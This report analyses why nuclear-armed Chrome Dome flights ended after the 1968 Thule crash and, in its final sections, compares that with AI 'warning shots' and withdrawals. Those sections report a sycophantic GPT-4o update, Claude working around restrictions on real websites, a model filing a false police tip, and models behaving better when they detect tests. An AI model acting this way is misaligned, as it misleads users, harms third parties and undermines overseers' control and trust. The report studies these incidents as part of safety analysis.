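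SAC put armed bombers back in the air in October 1969, when President Richard Nixon ordered a secret worldwide alert of American forces. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, argue that he wanted to alarm the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to make peace. State Department historians later found no definitive explanation in the records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. The airborne part of the alert was called Giant Lance. On 23 October SAC ordered bombers of its 92nd wing to fly nuclear-armed missions orbiting over eastern Alaska, starting late on 26 October. The Joint Chiefs ended the alert early on 30 October.

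The bombers of Giant Lance almost certainly carried nuclear weapons, 21 months after SAC had stopped carrying them on airborne alert. An order shows only what SAC intended, but the National Security Archive's summary of Burr and Kimball's research states that SAC carried out a nuclear-armed exercise.

This was possible because SAC had set up a programme in the late 1960s called Selective Employment of Air and Ground Alert, with a set of prepared orbits from which political leaders could choose in a crisis. The Alaskan orbit was one of them, and had the advantage of lying over American territory. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge the operation both ineffective and dangerous. The operation lasted little more than three days, so the chance of a crash was far smaller than in years of daily flights. But the order of January 1968 had ended armed flights only as a routine,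 and a president could still order them for another purpose within days and in secret.

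## Why the armed flights ended, and what follows for AI systems after incidents

The armed flights could have ended because of the risk of accidents, pressure from allies, their cost, or the missiles that had made them less necessary. All four factors existed by January 1968. A good explanation also has to account for the order, which came within a day of the Thule crash, covered every airborne alert flight, and removed the bombs but kept the aircraft flying.

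### Cost and allied politics

Cost is the weakest explanation for the end of the armed flights. At the 1961 price, four flights a day cost about $22 million a year in fuel and spare parts. That was about a third of one percent of the $6.25 billion that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara requested for strategic forces in fiscal 1967 in *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a Department of Defense draft memorandum to President Johnson. Saving money may well have mattered in 1966, when SAC dropped eight of the twelve daily sorties. But removing the bombs in 1968 saved almost nothing, because SAC kept flying the aircraft.

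Allied politics looks like a stronger explanation, since the order came on the same day that the Danish government publicly ruled out nuclear overflights of Greenland. But Denmark could object only to flights over its own territory. When Spain closed its airspace in 1966, SAC lost a route and kept flying elsewhere. It could have done the same after Denmark's statement by moving the Thule monitor out of Greenland's airspace, as it later did even for unarmed aircraft. Kristensen's *Secrecy On A Sliding Scale* reports that the Giant Lance routes of 1971 also avoided Greenland.

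The United States is also unlikely to have ordered an end to the armed flights as a concession to Denmark, because it then spent four months trying to regain the right to fly nuclear weapons over Greenland. Unredacted reports that Washington fought in the negotiations to restore both this right and the right to store the weapons there, but had to accept that both would require "prior consultations". According to the National Security Archive, the resulting agreement still allowed nuclear weapons into Greenland in a defence emergency.

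The Danes had also put up with the flights for years. Burr (2010) notes that Danish officials gradually became aware that the B-52s carried nuclear weapons and were uncomfortable about it, but did not want to raise the issue until the crash. Danish policy was the same in 1967 as in 1968, but the crash made the contradiction between that policy and the flights public. Allied politics therefore explains why it would have been hard to send armed bombers back over Greenland, but explains much less about why they stopped flying everywhere.

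### The missiles that replaced the bombers

In a 1965 memorandum, McNamara planned for 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, all in hardened silos, and 656 submarine missiles by mid-1967. The United States kept to those totals until the end of the Johnson administration. The Navy planned to have 56 percent of its missile submarines on station at all times, which comes to about 367 missiles hidden at sea. The four remaining Chrome Dome aircraft together carried 8 to 16 bombs.

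The memorandum also required these forces to be able to retaliate "independently of warning", which airborne alert was meant to provide in 1958. McNamara's analysts tested the missiles against a surprise attack in July 1968. In one pessimistic case, the Soviet Union concentrated on the underground centres that controlled the Minuteman missiles and put more than 500 of the missiles out of action. They found that the surviving missiles, together with those on submarines, were still more than enough to retaliate.

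The weakness of submarines was that their orders would come from radio transmitters that the memorandum described as "extremely vulnerable", with no satisfactory temporary back-up. This was probably the best remaining argument for keeping bombers in the air, because their crews were in regular radio contact with SAC, but it was not a very good one. Under positive control the bombers also needed a coded order before they could attack, and four aircraft could not have made up for the loss of several hundred missiles.

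The missiles explain why the United States could stop the armed flights, but not why it stopped when it did. Everything McNamara had planned for mid-1967 was due six months before the crash at Thule, yet SAC was still flying four armed sorties a day when the crash happened.

### How dangerous were the flights?

The crash rate below is this report's own estimate. Chrome Dome flew roughly 24,000 armed sorties between November 1961 and the crash at Thule. About 20,000 came before Palomares and 3,000 to 4,500 after it, depending on when in 1966 SAC cut the number of flights. The number of crashes depends on what counts. Palomares and Thule were the two that scattered plutonium abroad, but the Maryland crash of 1964 also belongs to the programme. The last row of the table adds the airborne alert flights from 1959 to late 1961 and the two crashes of early 1961.

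| Crashes counted | Sorties | Average rate | One crash every, at 12 a day | One crash every, at 4 a day | 95% range for the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palomares, Thule | 24,000 | 1 per 12,000 | 2.7 years | 8.2 years | 1 per 3,300 to 1 per 99,000 |
| The same and Maryland | 24,000 | 1 per 8,000 | 1.8 years | 5.5 years | 1 per 2,700 to 1 per 39,000 |
| The same, Goldsboro and Yuba City | 33,000 | 1 per 6,600 | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 1 per 2,800 to 1 per 20,000 |

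The ranges are based on a Poisson process, which assumes that crashes are independent and equally likely on every sortie. They are wide because each is based on only two, three or five crashes. They account only for chance, so any change in the aircraft, crews or routes would add to the uncertainty. Some of the early flights in the last row may not have carried bombs, which would make that rate somewhat worse.

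Officials learned hardly anything new from Thule about how often armed bombers crash, which matters for the decision to end the flights. On 20 January 1968, an analyst who counted the Maryland and Palomares crashes would have estimated about one crash per 12,000 sorties. Two days later, with Thule included, the estimate would have been one per 8,000. That rate is 50% higher, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

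They had also known since the near-miss at Goldsboro in 1961 that a crash could come close to causing a nuclear explosion. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, points out that the Pentagon stopped the flights only seven years later. If the danger of an explosion had been the deciding reason, the flights should have ended after Goldsboro, but the Air Force repaired its hardware instead.

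The response to a crash seems to have depended heavily on how far other weapons could do the bombers' job. In 1961 SAC had few missiles, and the flights continued. By 1966 it had hundreds, and it cut the flights by two thirds. By 1968 the full missile force was due to be in place, and the flights stopped carrying bombs. Three episodes can't prove this, especially since the crashes of 1966 and 1968, unlike those of 1961, contaminated foreign territory. But this explanation fits the timing better than a growing fear of accidents does.

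### An opportunity for the programme's critics

Unredacted gives the most direct explanation for the order's timing. Some senior Defense Department officials already wanted to end the programme, and the crash at Thule "finally gave them that opportunity". The dispute before Palomares and the partial cut of 1966 support this, as does the speed of the order, since people who had already made up their minds needed only a day. But Unredacted quotes no record of the decision and refers readers to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* for background, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other.

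The balance of power in the Pentagon also helped end the flights. Poole calls the sidelining of the Joint Chiefs the "dominant theme" of these years. Their chairman had reduced their split recommendations from forty in 1965 to six in 1967 so that they could present McNamara with a united front, but civilians overrode them more often anyway. McNamara himself was due to be replaced at the end of February. After a second accident of the same kind in two years, the Chiefs would have had to defend flights by four aircraft to a Secretary who had overruled them on much larger questions.

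North Korea seized the American ship Pueblo the day after the order, and the Tet offensive in Vietnam began a week later. Either crisis would have given SAC a reason to ask for its armed flights back, but the flights stayed grounded until the brief secret alert of October 1969.

Sagan is more interested in whether organisations learn from accidents than in the Pentagon's politics. He compares two schools of thought, one of which holds that a well-run organisation can operate a dangerous technology safely through back-ups, training and the study of its mistakes. The other holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are complicated and leave little time to intervene, and that back-ups can create new dangers. Sagan thinks the history of American nuclear weapons supports the second school more, and the Thule monitor is one of his main examples. In his view, the end of the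 armed flights is poor evidence that SAC had learned to run them more safely, because people outside SAC removed the bombs.

These accounts suggest that the crash prompted the end of the armed flights, but that missiles had already made stopping acceptable and the Pentagon's critics had already prepared the argument for it. Without the missiles, the Air Force would probably have responded to the crash by moving the Thule monitor and fixing the cabin heaters. The four armed flights a day could easily have continued for several more years if the crash had not happened.

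### The bombs stayed the same

The journalist Eric Schlosser takes up a different problem in *Command and Control* (2013), his history of American nuclear weapons accidents. Ending the flights meant fewer occasions when a bomb might burn or fall out of the sky, but it did not change the bombs themselves, which remained on ground alert, on missiles and in storage.

The Thule crash led Carl Walske, who advised the Secretary of Defense on atomic energy and had gone to Denmark to deal with the aftermath, to distrust the weapons laboratories' usual assurance that the odds of an accidental nuclear explosion were one in a million. Schlosser explains that the laboratories rarely said whether this meant the odds for one weapon or a whole type of weapon, or for one year or a whole service life. In March 1968 Walske set new limits of one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon in normal conditions,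 and one in a million in "abnormal environments" such as a burning aircraft.

The National Security Archive, drawing on an internal history by the Sandia laboratory, instead gives the standard as an annual risk of one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. The two versions are close for normal conditions, because a lifetime risk of one in a billion for each of 10,000 weapons adds up to one in 100,000 for the arsenal, or one in a million a year if weapons last ten years.

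Nobody knew whether the existing bombs met the standard. Sandia set up a nuclear safety department, whose head, William Stevens, went through the military's accident reports. The official list had thirteen serious accidents, but a study for Sandia found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents between 1950 and March 1968. Twenty-three weapons had been directly exposed to fire and none had exploded. That record is statistically compatible with a risk as high as 12 percent per fire, since even at that risk there would be about a 5 percent chance (0.88^23) of no explosions.

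Stan Spray's group at Sandia then burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would fail. The group found that charring could make a circuit board conduct electricity, and that melted solder could reconnect a broken circuit. Engineers had assumed that current could not pass between circuits that did not touch. In most bombs, the wires that armed the weapon ran through the same junction box as the wires that kept it safe.

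In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts named four weapons that needed attention on a "time urgent" basis, according to the National Security Archive. One was the B28, the bomb involved in both the Palomares and Thule accidents. SAC had taken a day to change how it deployed the bombs, but the Defense Department took eleven more years, until 1979, to accept the recommended design changes in principle.

Sandia's Project Crescent tried to create a "supersafe" bomb that would not explode or scatter plutonium in any conceivable accident. Schlosser writes that the Air Force was unenthusiastic at first but grew more interested because such a bomb might allow SAC to resume airborne alert. The design needed so much casing and padding that it would have weighed three to four times as much as most hydrogen bombs, and the Air Force never built it.

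Schlosser is right that ending the armed flights left the weapons unrepaired, but that doesn't mean it distracted people from repairing them. Walske's standards came only two months after the Thule crash. A better criticism is that ending the flights removed the most visible danger, which left the remaining work without an obvious deadline.

### Warning shots in AI

Nobody seems to have used the end of Chrome Dome as a precedent for withdrawing AI systems. The nearest debate is about "warning shots", meaning incidents that fall short of a catastrophe but are alarming enough to change what companies or governments do.

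Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Catching AIs red-handed* (2024) that catching a model in a deliberate attempt to cause harm would be very useful, because developers could study and try to correct the behaviour and would have evidence to persuade others of the danger. Later that year, Shlegeris was more doubtful in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He expected some staff to call for the model's withdrawal and others to reply that the model was extremely valuable, that one incident proved little and that competitors would carry on.

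Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had gone further in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). His main example was the COVID-19 pandemic, after which governments still did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. If they could not manage that, he saw little reason to expect them to respond sensibly to an AI incident.

Chrome Dome is a partial counterexample to Soares, because a second crash ended a practice that a powerful organisation wanted to keep. It fits Shlegeris's argument fairly well, since the Pentagon withdrew the bombs only after they had lost most of their value.

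### Two AI withdrawals

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

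The second case is closer to the 1968 order. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

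| | Chrome Dome, 1968 | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What stopped | Nuclear weapons on airborne alert flights | One version of a model | Live internet access during internal evaluations |
| Who could order it | SAC's superiors in the Pentagon, or SAC itself | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Substitute | Missiles, and bombers on ground alert | The previous version | Tests on simulated or offline websites |
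| Did it resume? | For a few days in October 1969 | Not that version, but model updates continued | Too early to tell |

In its rollback, OpenAI withdrew a faulty product but kept the practice that had produced it, training models partly on what users like and releasing frequent updates. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such problems as reasons to block a release. The closest parallel in the history of airborne alert is the Air Force's response to the crashes of 1961. Fixing the product without ending the practice was reasonable in OpenAI's case because the fault lay in one version and users could go back to a better one within a day.

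Anthropic changed the conditions in which it ran its models but not the models themselves, much as SAC removed the bombs but kept the aircraft flying. Schlosser's point therefore applies, because a model that works around restrictions will still do so in a test without internet access, though the consequences will be smaller. The suspension also covered only evaluations. Claude continued to use the live internet for customers, just as armed bombers stayed on ground alert after 1968. Simulated websites also have a drawback that SAC did not face. They make tests less realistic, and a model that notices the simulation may behave better than it would on a real site.

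### Competitors, hidden failures and revenue

McNamara was responsible for both the bombers and the missiles that replaced them, so although SAC may have lost prestige when the flights ended, the Defense Department as a whole did not lose strength. When an AI company withdraws a product, the best substitute may belong to a competitor. Society might lose very little by the change, but the company would lose customers. That gives companies a reason to prefer repairs, and to withdraw only what they can replace themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

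The 1968 order also cost nobody any revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. The removal was not a response to an incident, but the same customers would presumably have protested if safety had been the reason. SAC's flights had supporters too, but they were officers whom the Secretary of Defense could overrule.

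The largest difference is probably how failures come to light. SAC could not overlook the loss of a B-52, and it knew how many sorties it had flown, so even three crashes are enough to estimate a rough accident rate. An AI model can do harm that nobody notices. Fortune reported in October 2026 that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If a company notices one such action in ten, three known incidents imply about thirty in total, and outsiders usually know neither what share the company notices nor how many times the model has run. A company that misses most incidents could continue a practice for years because its record looked clean, even though it had no good reason to trust that record.
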